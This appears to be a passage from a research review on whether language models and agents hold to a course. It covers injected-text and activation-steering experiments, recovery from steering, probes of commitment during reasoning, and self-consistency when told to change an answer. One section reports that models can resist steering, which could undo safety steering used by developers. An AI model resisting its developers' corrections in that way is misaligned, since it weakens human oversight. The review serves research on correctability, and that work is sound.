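From each saved point, some continuations receive the correction, some receive an unrelated message of the same length, and some receive nothing. The last group is needed because runs can diverge without any disturbance. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026), which studied loops that fed a model's output back to it, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time. With 100 continuations per condition, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points. Testing the four strengths and two controls at each of the four times would take 2,400 runs.

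Each run should continue for at least 30 files after the message to distinguish a lasting switch from a relapse. The harness should keep the full record throughout, because otherwise the agent might relapse only because the correction had dropped out of the context. Kaplanski found that lasting changes were much rarer when the loop discarded older text.

Further continuations can test what keeps the agent following the old plan. *Layered Mutability* (2026) uses a similar design for an agent with long-term memory. The experimenters changed the agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memories and then restored the original description. The agent's responses stayed nearly as far from those of an unchanged agent as they had been before the restoration. The stored memories might explain this, but the agent might also be sensitive to any change in its context. The design therefore adds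 a condition that also clears the memories. In the file task, researchers could clear the old plan text, reset the converted files, or do both.

The most informative step would be to delete the correction after the agent has begun to comply. In the plain sum, with the values used above, a 30-token correction to a 400-token plan gives the new plan an 88% chance. If the agent then writes 100 tokens supporting the new plan and the correction is deleted, the old plan's chance rises back to 95%. Without the correction, the new plan becomes as likely as the old one only once it has as much text supporting it, however long the old plan's text was. If older text instead loses 0.1% of its weight per token, about 700 tokens are enough even after a very long task.

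Researchers would therefore compare the dose needed after 15 files with the dose needed after 30, and do the same for the amount of new work needed before the switch survives the deletion. If both double, the plain sum is enough to explain the persistence. If both level off, the agent has settled into something like an attractor, although a limit like the one Hu's team found could also make the dose level off.

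## Attractor-like behaviour in text generation

Studying whether generated text resists being pushed off course does not require an agent. A model that only writes has no tools or files, so a disturbance can change only its text or its internal state.

A state could persist at several levels, and finding a basin at one level does not show there is one at another. The shortest level is a forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Each layer of the network sends an activation, a long list of numbers, to the next.

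| Level | What could carry a state forward |
|---|---|
| Within one forward pass | The activations, as they move from layer to layer |
| Across the tokens of one reply | The text so far, and the stored activations for it |
| Across turns | The text that the software keeps and sends back to the model |

### Pushing a loop that rereads its own output

Kaplanski studied the longest of these levels. In the main experiment, Kaplanski gave gpt-4o-mini a short opening text to continue, added the reply to the text, and repeated this for 30 steps. Each reply was about 600 characters long. At step 15, Kaplanski replaced the model's reply with a passage from another run of the same loop that read like a plausible continuation. Kaplanski tested eight passage lengths, from 20 to 400 tokens, with 200 runs for each.

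To detect a change of course, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of each run into a vector that reflects their content and style, then grouped the vectors into 12 clusters, each of which stands in for a basin.

The first measure, raw switching, is the share of runs that end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same opening. It rose from 42% with 20 injected tokens to 51% with 50 and 67% with 400. The half-effect dose, at which half the runs switch, was about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences.

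Undisturbed twins differ about 35% of the time, so the loop is harder to redirect than it appears. The injected text raises that rate by only about 15 percentage points at the half-effect dose, and by only 32 at 400 tokens.

The half-effect dose is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens. Kaplanski used only five kinds of opening text, and the effect of length may differ between them. In a smaller experiment, with ten runs for each percentage, switching rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200 after philosophical openings but never exceeded 40% after emotional ones.

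Raw switching rises gradually with the dose, whereas an attractor should produce a threshold. But an average over many runs can look gradual even if each run has a sharp threshold, just as averaging can make steps in neural activity look like a ramp.

Kaplanski's stricter measure, persistent escape, counts runs that change cluster as soon as the passage arrives and end in that new cluster. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at once. Of these, 32 ended in the same new cluster, 13 ended in the original one and 24 ended somewhere else. Persistent escape was therefore only 16%. Two other ways of grouping the texts gave 10% and 39.5%, and no grouping reached 50% at any dose up to 400 tokens.

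The clusters are an imperfect substitute for basins. A method that looks for dense regions found only one or two in this loop, so a run that moves between two of the 12 clusters may not have left its basin. The clusters also differed more in style, such as sentimental storytelling or technical tutorial, than in topic, and an agent could change its style without changing its plan.

Kaplanski also tried to draw a landscape for the loops. In the double well, a ball that has had time to settle has a probability density ρ proportional to exp(−U/D) at each position, so −ln ρ gives the height in units of the noise. Kaplanski applied this formula to the loops and got barrier heights that typically varied by 14 to 24% with the analysis settings. Undisturbed runs had the highest barrier under almost all settings, but Kaplanski treats the landscape as a description and does not convert its heights into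 doses. A loop whose text keeps growing may never settle in the way the formula requires.

### Memory and apparent depth

In the runs described so far, the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history and added longer passages. Each percentage in the table is a share of all runs in that condition.

| Memory | Tokens injected | Changed cluster at once | Changed at once and ended outside the original cluster | Changed at once and ended in that same new cluster |
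|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 400 | 34.5% | 28% | 16% |
| Full | 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| Full | 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| Full | 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| Full | 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The 28% follows from the run counts above. Kaplanski reports 36%, which is impossible if only 34.5% of runs changed cluster.

With full history, 75 to 80% of runs escaped their original cluster at doses of 1,500 tokens or more. Fewer ended in the cluster they had first moved to, so large doses dislodged runs more reliably than they sent them to a particular cluster. Some of this movement would have happened without a dose. The 35% disagreement between twins is not a suitable baseline for that movement, because it compares the final states of two runs, while escape is measured against a run's own earlier state.

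Long passages helped more runs escape when they combined several different texts. When Kaplanski repeated a single text to the same length, only 54 to 58% of runs escaped. This is consistent with the limit Hu's team found for repeated assertions.

Kaplanski concludes that lasting change is rarer with limited memory because the injected passage drops out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, but the published details do not support this explanation. After the injection, the model writes 14 more replies, or about 8,400 characters. A 400-token passage takes up about 1,600 characters, so all of it still fits within the 12,000-character limit at the end. The beginning of the original text drops out instead, which should make lasting change easier.

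The results also differ before memory could have had any effect. Neither loop has dropped any text when a 400-token passage arrives, so about the same share of runs should change cluster at once, but the shares were 34.5% and 68%. One likely reason is that Kaplanski fitted the clusters separately in each experiment, which would put their boundaries in different places. Under both memory rules, about four in five of the runs that changed cluster at once ended outside the original cluster. The comparison at 400 tokens is therefore poor evidence that memory affects how long a change lasts, and Kaplanski tested higher doses only with full history.

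Loops that replace the text at every step give better evidence that memory rules matter. In one such loop, the model paraphrases its input, and the paraphrase becomes the entire input for the next step. When an injected passage replaced the paraphrase, 92% of runs switched if the passage was 80 tokens long, and 98% if it was 200. But this reveals little about how strongly the model holds to a course, because the software had discarded the old text.

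Kaplanski then showed the model the same passage for one step but kept the model's own paraphrase as the next input. Only 32% of runs switched at 80 tokens and 18% at 200. In the loop that keeps adding text, the same change lowered switching from 54% to 40% at 80 tokens and from 70% to 36% at 200. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

The same model can therefore appear to have almost no basin or a fairly deep one, depending on which earlier text the software keeps in context. Compaction works partly like replacing that text, so if the summary omits an agent's old plan, the agent may abandon it without being persuaded to.

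Kaplanski also injected the passage at different steps. In the loop that adds text, a 200-token passage switched 60% of runs at step 5, 54% at step 15 and 62% at step 25. In a simulated conversation between a user and an assistant, 80 tokens of off-topic text switched 72%, 78% and 52% of runs at the same steps. The conversation may have become harder to redirect by step 25, but text injected then also has only four more steps to take effect. In the loop that adds text, the last 4,000 characters still include a passage injected at step 25, which raises the measured switching and could hide a similar decline.

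The content of a passage matters as well as its length. In a small experiment with the loop that adds text, plausible passages switched 54% of runs, compared with 24% for off-topic text and 18% for random words. A 40-token correction could therefore have a large or negligible effect, depending on what it says.

These doses are not a reliable guide to current agents, because gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, is far behind today's models. Kaplanski repeated some of the work on another small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, where plausible passages switched 38% of runs, compared with 54% on gpt-4o-mini. The repeated work did not include the half-effect dose or persistent escape.

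### Derailing and repairing an answer

Akarlar looked for basins across the tokens of a single answer. For example, when Qwen2.5-1.5B completes a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes names Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes Yangon. Akarlar replaced the activation in one layer of a run that had begun one way with the activation from a run that had gone the other way, then let the model continue.

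Akarlar reports peak rates of 87.5% for derailing correct answers and 33.3% for repairing false ones, and concludes from them that a false answer is a stable attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Both figures are the best result from 28 layers, and each layer had only 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Averaged over all layers, the rates are 68.5% for derailment and 16.0% for repair. If the true repair rate were 16% in every layer, at least one of the 28 would reach 33.3% by chance more than half the time. Neither rate varies between layers more than chance would produce, so the best layers may not be special. The gap between the averages is too large to be sampling noise in the trials, but every layer was tested on the same eight prompts.

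The results for layer 20 also differ between analyses that seem to use the same intervention, a single transplant at step 1.

| Analysis | False answers repaired | Correct answers derailed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Comparison of durations | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | Not tested |

With 24 trials, one more success raises a rate by about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain much of this. The 33.3% may also be a labelling error, since it matches the result for layer 24.

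This uncertainty weakens Akarlar's claim that an answer can escape the false basin only under sustained intervention. When the transplant lasted four steps instead of one, repairs rose from three (12.5%) to eight (33.3%). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. In the comparison of steps, a single transplant succeeded seven times.

The more serious problem is that the derailment rate has no baseline, and the model usually gets these prompts wrong even without a transplant. When Akarlar sampled new answers without one, only 10.4% were correct. In the repair trials, about 17% of answers were neither clearly correct nor clearly false. If the same share of the new answers were unclear, about 73% would be false, slightly more than the average derailment rate of 68.5%.

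How much of the derailment this explains depends on how strongly the beginning of a correct answer determines the rest. The missing control is to transplant an activation from one correct run into another and count how many answers become false. If 10% did, most of the asymmetry would remain, whereas at 60% most of it would disappear.

An asymmetry that survived this control could still arise without a deep basin. A transplant in a late layer can largely determine the next token, and once "Yangon" is in the text, the model will tend to write what is true of Yangon. The false word would then act as lasting evidence, as in the simple sum.

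Some of the difference between prompts also exists before the model begins to answer. Akarlar used the activation at the end of each prompt to predict how often the model would answer falsely, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and actual rates. The prediction mainly distinguished between types of prompt, such as arithmetic and questions about invented theories. Within the three largest types, the correlations were not statistically significant. The model has no correct description of an invented theory to recall, so a false answer may have few likely alternatives.

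### Basins inside a single forward pass

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for basins within one forward pass. They tested versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Starting from a real activation x, they constructed a circle of altered activations with the same length:

γ(θ) = |x| · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

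Here x̂ is the direction of x, u is a direction at right angles to it, and θ is the angle moved around the circle. The team sent points on this circle through one or more layers, f, and measured the speed at which the output changes with the angle:

speed = |d f(γ(θ)) / dθ|

The layers pack neighbouring points on the circle relatively close together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

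Real activations lay in regions of low speed. On a circle through two real activations, the speed usually peaked between them. Artificial activations with matching statistics tended to share one region, with no peak between them. The height of the peak alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As artificial activations passed through more layers, the network's response to them also became more like its response to real ones, which the team interprets as error correction.

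These are basins in a looser sense than the valleys of the double well. An activation passes once through a fixed series of different layers, so it has limited time to settle. Low speed also means only slower than elsewhere on the circle, which does not prove that nearby points converge.

The basins did help the team control a model. Steering means adding a vector to an activation to change what the model does, and a suitable vector can make Llama switch from English to Chinese. The team chose the strength of this vector separately for each token, to put the activation at the lowest point of the Chinese basin. On text from a different source than the tuning data, the model's top choice was Chinese for 77.9% of tokens, compared with 74.8% when the team used the best single strength for every token. The improvement is small, but it supports the idea that steering works by moving activations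 between basins.

In another experiment, the team steered only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's response to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusal. The model normally answers this question, but this time it refused, and the activations for later tokens fell into the refusal basin without being steered. This could be because the opening words of a refusal make further refusal likely, because later tokens can draw on the steered token's stored activations, or both. The experiment does not separate these effects.

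### Recovery while the push continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a reply can also recover from steering partway through, which is evidence about persistence across tokens. They asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering every token of the answer towards an unrelated concept.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt was mostly relevant, although it mentioned Snell's law, a law of optics. Another model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

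Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of almost 4,900 steered answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of answers. In 7,892 answers without steering, no model restarted. These figures include only restarts that the model announced, so any silent recoveries would raise them.

In the double well, a steady push that has moved the ball into another valley also tends to keep it there. Noise could carry the ball back, but the language model can also change course in response to the text it has just written. The team tested this by giving the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model with steering turned off. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. Reading off-topic text was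 therefore enough to trigger a restart. The model's own output helped to overturn its current choice, whereas activity in a circuit with self-excitation strengthens that choice.

On-topic text in the context explains less of what happens after the restart, accounting for about half of the improvement in relevance. With steering on and no helpful text to build on, answers scored 8.7 for relevance. Steered continuations of an on-topic passage written without steering scored 30.4, and the text that the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5.

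The other half may be partly a selection effect. The team's term for these episodes covers only restarts that improved the answer, so the 447 corrections in this comparison had probably already succeeded, while the supplied passages were not selected for success. A fairer test would include all restarts, successful or not.

Some of the model's internal features also contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, while disabling random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery.

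A prompt had a much larger effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts to 31.7% and recoveries to 14.8%, so how readily a model returns to its task depends partly on the prompt. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

Resistance of this kind could be useful against an attacker who tampers with a model's activations. It could also undo steering that developers use as a safety measure, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish such steering from an attack. A user's correction gives a model more information because it arrives as text, which can include who is asking for the change and why.

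## When a model settles on an action while reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so choosing one action can take hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model may settle on an action partway through, much as Luo's rats seemed to commit before the clicks ended. If researchers could find that point, they could test whether a correction works better before it than after it.

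### Two ways to find a commitment point

In forced answering, researchers cut the reasoning off after, say, 200 tokens, add words that call for an immediate answer, and record the probability of each option. They repeat this at many cut-off points. The commitment point is usually defined as the earliest cut-off after which the most probable option never changes. The added words slightly disturb the process being measured, because they make the model choose when it might have kept reasoning.

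A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the model's eventual choice from its activations, without changing the reasoning. Researchers train it on reasoning whose outcome they know, then test it on new reasoning. If it predicts well from activations halfway through the reasoning, those activations already contain information about the choice, though the model may not be using it.

### Choosing a move in a grid world

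In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, chose its moves in a 9-by-9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens, then moved left, right, up or down.

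The team forced a choice at about 77 points in the reasoning for each of 1,276 decisions. The preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before settling, and the median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the team could also identify a sentence that stated the final choice. In all but one, the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

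The lead is long partly because the definition required the sentence to be a conclusion that named the chosen move, with no other move mentioned afterwards. The model had usually discussed possible moves much earlier, and in 63% of decisions its preference settled only after it had named at least one candidate.

The model's preference strengthened gradually. The action it eventually chose had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. The chance that the preferred action would change by the next check fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last tenth.

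The preferred action could stay the same throughout the second half of the checks without a moment of commitment. If it switched at random, with a 1.9% chance at every check, the median case would still show no switch in the last 36 checks, nearly half of the 77. The falling rate of switching is better evidence that the model was settling.

New information about the grid rarely explained changes in the model's preferred action. The team asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door at successive points in its reasoning. Of 682 changes in the preferred action, only 14 coincided with any of these answers going from right to wrong or wrong to right. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the wall was there.

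### Sudden or gradual

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a much sharper transition in the same model when it answered maths, logic and science questions. Typically, one sentence raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as any other sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, this sentence came 43 to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test. In a Gemma model from Google, it came after only 13 to 23%.

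The two results may be compatible, because Okcu and colleagues averaged over many decisions, and averaging can hide sudden jumps, as it can in recordings of single neurons. But six switches per decision do not look like one jump. Scalena and colleagues also kept only cases where reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which favours large jumps.

In a further test, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the key sentence, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to that sentence and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61%. The comparison is uneven because in the first case the model could still read its earlier work intact. The later text also had some influence, since changing half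 of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

### Pushing a choice as it forms

Okcu's team also disturbed the model's reasoning by taking the prompt from one decision and adding the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they forced the model to choose, the move that matched the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally chosen for that prompt. Even the first tenth of the other reasoning was enough to shift the choice. Telling the model to disregard the transplanted text changed its forced choice in only 5.8% of cases, but the model had no chance to reason again before answering.

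In another experiment, the team added one sentence to the model's reasoning. It suggested double-checking and then asserted that the second most likely move was correct. The table shows how often the forced choice switched to that move.

| Probability of the eventual action before the sentence | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
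| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in 9.6% of cases, so the content of the sentence mattered. The suggestion also worked less often later in the reasoning. Controlling for the suggestion's position weakened the correlation between confidence and resistance from −0.42 to −0.18.

This comes close to testing how commitment affects the correction dose, but the same pattern could appear without a barrier if a correction simply subtracted a fixed amount from the log-odds of the chosen action. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.999 correspond to log-odds of 0.8, 2.9 and 6.9. A sentence that always lowered the log-odds by 4 would reverse the first two choices but not the third.

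The team forced a choice immediately after the sentence, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have returned to its earlier preference if it had continued. The sentence also appeared as the model's own thought, and a user's message might have more or less influence.

Editing activations worked far less well than editing text. The team added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing those activations with ones from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The edits may have had so little effect because the earlier reasoning remained in the context. Akarlar's transplants, by contrast, came at the start of an answer, before the model had written much. Other layers or kinds of edit might give more control.

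### Tool choices that are readable before reasoning begins

An agent's choice of whether to use a tool may form much earlier than its choice of a move. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 (chance is 0.5) at predicting whether it would call a tool. The score dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was nearly perfect by the end.

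The team then steered the models. They calculated the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not, then added it to induce a call or subtracted it to suppress one. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the choice. Each figure is based on 100 examples.

| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
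| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 7 to 79%, but the lowest figure at full strength is 11%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect was specific to tool use.

The reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained without steering that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. McKenzie's models sometimes detected that steering had diverted them, but here the written reasoning helped steering change the model's action.

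These results do not establish that the models had decided before they began to reason. The steering continued throughout the reasoning, so it did not test the effect of the early state alone. The probes may also have detected something simpler than a decision. Some prompts offered no suitable tool, and activations that represent this fact would predict the choice even if the model had not yet made it.

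Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text would help. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for a model that can act or abstain. The text-only classifier scored 0.631, while probes scored only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and 0.976 at the end. So a model's choice about whether to act can't always be decoded early.

Forced answering supports the idea that tool choices form early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B's choice of tool stayed the same from before it began reasoning until it finished in 97.7% of cases. Its answer stayed the same for 58.6% of multiple-choice questions but only 19.4% of maths problems. Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in 32% of queries overall, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures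 depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

Many changes were also brief. Counting only answers that persisted for several sentences reduced Qwen3-4B's average number of switches on the maths problems from 7.2 to 1.6. Some of the six switches per decision in the grid world may have been brief too.

Question difficulty explains part of the variation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared probes and forced answers with a separate model that read the reasoning and looked for a conclusion. On general-knowledge questions, probes and forced answers identified the final answer long before the separate model could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at more similar rates. A model may settle early on an easy question because it needs little reasoning to answer it.

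Even a confident early prediction can change. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would print. After the model had considered each option, the probe predicted, with about 90% confidence, an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the two versions, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

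### A readable answer may not be a decision

Han, Kim and Jeon's *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) questions what answer probes detect. A model that compares several options writes their names while reasoning. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe could therefore be detecting the option the model is about to mention, even if the model eventually chooses another.

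To separate the two, the team trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next option the model would name and the other to predict its final answer. Both used activations from just before the model named a wrong option, when it had not yet named the right one. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles that it went on to solve.

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | Chance |
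|---|---|---|
| Next option named | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

A probe could read the model's final answer only briefly. It identified the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after. A lasting decision should leave a more durable signal, if the probe can read it.

A poor result could also mean that the probe was not sensitive enough, so the team added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. The probe identified the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Any natural signal of the same kind was therefore weak, but the model might encode its answer in a form that this probe cannot detect.

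In an exploratory experiment, the team also replaced the activation before one name with an activation from just before a different name. This made the model write the different name next in 70% of cases but changed its final answer in only 0.5%.

The objection does not apply everywhere. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, and the probes could use all of the reasoning so far. The next-option probe beat its baseline by 23 percentage points and the final-answer probe by 63. Even before the model had named any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was not just detecting which option was right.

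The team could not tell why the results reversed, because the model, task and type of probe had all changed. A matched comparison failed because some of the probes did not train properly. The early tool predictions could reflect how suitable the available tools were. They are unlikely to reflect an upcoming mention of a tool, since those probes used activations from before hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

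A change in a forced answer also doesn't always mean that the model has changed its decision. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) interrupted three versions of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, during long additions. The models could often give the right total before any reasoning, usually failed in the middle, and recovered near the end. Interrupting a model halfway through a sum can produce a partial result even if the model could otherwise have given the total.

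Dalton counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct. By that standard, at most 18.8% of runs in any group had committed by halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% by the 80% mark.

The same experiments show that information a probe can read from a model's activations need not control the model's answer. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted whether a column would receive a carried 1 with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Yet moving the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer, and two more elaborate edits also failed to control the carry reliably. The carry might still matter to the calculation if the model spreads it across more tokens or layers than these edits reached.

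### Stable when left alone

Even a genuine decision that lasts until the end of the reasoning may be easy to overturn. While a model reasons about one action, its prompt does not change and no user objects, so a weak preference can last as long as a strong one. In the double well with very little noise, the ball stays put for a very long time at both a = 1 and a = 2, even though removing the deeper valley, at a = 2, takes almost three times the push.

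In the grid world, preferences that were stable in undisturbed reasoning also often changed when challenged. When the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, the model switched to another preference at some later check in only 8.9% of cases if its reasoning was undisturbed. But one contrary sentence changed the forced choice in 62.5% of cases, even when the probability was 0.95 or more.

A user's correction also usually arrives between stretches of reasoning. If the harness delivers it at the next step, the model takes the current action first, then starts reasoning again with the correction in its context. In the grid world, the earlier commitment would not carry over, because the model never saw its past moves or reasoning. In an ordinary agent, the record of earlier actions and any written plan could carry it into the next step.

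## How a model's own earlier choices affect its later ones

An agent rereads its earlier choices at every step. If seeing a choice makes a model more likely to repeat it, a plan could sustain itself, much as a winning group of neurons stays active by exciting itself. Most experiments on this question use single answers, which researchers can show, hide or swap more easily than a whole plan.

### Hiding the first answer

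*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) adapted experiments on human changes of mind to a language model. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then presented advice from a fictional language model and asked for a final answer. The advice opposed the first answer, supported it or was blank, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The model's first answer stayed visible in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half.

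The hidden condition is possible because a language model has no memory of an answer that is missing from its context. Researchers couldn't run it on people, who remember what they said.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | About 12% | 0% |
| Supporting | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

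The 12% follows from the other figures in its column. It reflects random sampling and the changed prompt, since the model had learned nothing new. Showing the model its first answer eliminated even these changes of answer and raised its confidence in the first answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the task was to say which of two numbers was even, the team sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed this false "first answer" in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it was not just copying what it saw. The effect also persisted when the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, so it does not depend on the facts being in the model's weights while the answer is in the context.

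GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept an answer more often when it was visible than when it was hidden. A small DeepSeek model could not follow the adviser at all, which ruled out most of the comparison.

### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

To judge whether the model changed its mind too readily, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian observer, which combines its initial confidence with the advice according to the rules of probability. If the observer has confidence p in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy q picks the other option, its new confidence is

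p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this equals 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, so the observer becomes less sure but keeps its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the observer's. A drop of that size would lower 0.8 to 0.37, and the answer would change. Supporting advice raised Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as much as the observer's.

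The formula also implies that the observer should switch whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeds the observer's confidence. The next table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
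| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information. Gemma still usually deferred to that adviser unless its own confidence was above 0.77.

When Gemma could see its answer, it never changed it without advice. Yet opposing advice still changed its confidence about twice as much as it should have, after the team subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. A single fixed basin depth cannot easily explain both results, because a deep basin should make the model react too little to opposing advice, and a shallow one should let it drift when it gets no advice.

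An attractor model could fit these results with two quantities: how strongly seeing its earlier answer keeps the language model at that answer, and how strongly opposing text moves it away. An experiment that sends a correction and records only whether the model switches measures their combined effect, in which the two errors can cancel. When Gemma received opposing advice, its final confidence averaged 0.30 below the Bayesian value with its answer hidden, but only 0.09 above it with the answer shown.

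Gemma's switching rate fell steeply around the confidence levels in the table, which resembles the threshold that the attractor account predicts. Simply adding up evidence also produces a threshold, and the calibration used in this experiment would have made it sharper. The team divided the model's log-odds by 3.3 to calibrate its confidence, but the model chose its answers using the undivided values. A calibrated confidence of 0.6 therefore meant a 79% chance of giving that answer. Kumaran and colleagues also took a statistical model that had no barrier and fitted it to Gemma's answers on factual questions. It used initial confidence, the advice (with extra weight for opposition) and whether the first answer was visible, and it then predicted Gemma's behaviour on maths problems well.

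The Bayesian standard does not apply to most user corrections, because they are not uncertain evidence. A user who writes "I meant grey" has settled which chairs to order, and an agent should follow the correction however confident it was about blue.

### Whose answer it is

When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different language model, showing Gemma that answer no longer affected how often it changed the answer. Gemma changed it in 33.2% of cases when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with itself.

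However, a model can be overconfident in an answer it did not choose. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put each possible answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's own turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Averaged over six open-weight models, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Because the test included every option, the models would not have chosen most of these answers themselves.

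An agent's plan and tool calls also appear in its own turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's. A harness could also present a plan as the user's, but the agent might then treat it as a user instruction, which could make the plan harder to abandon.

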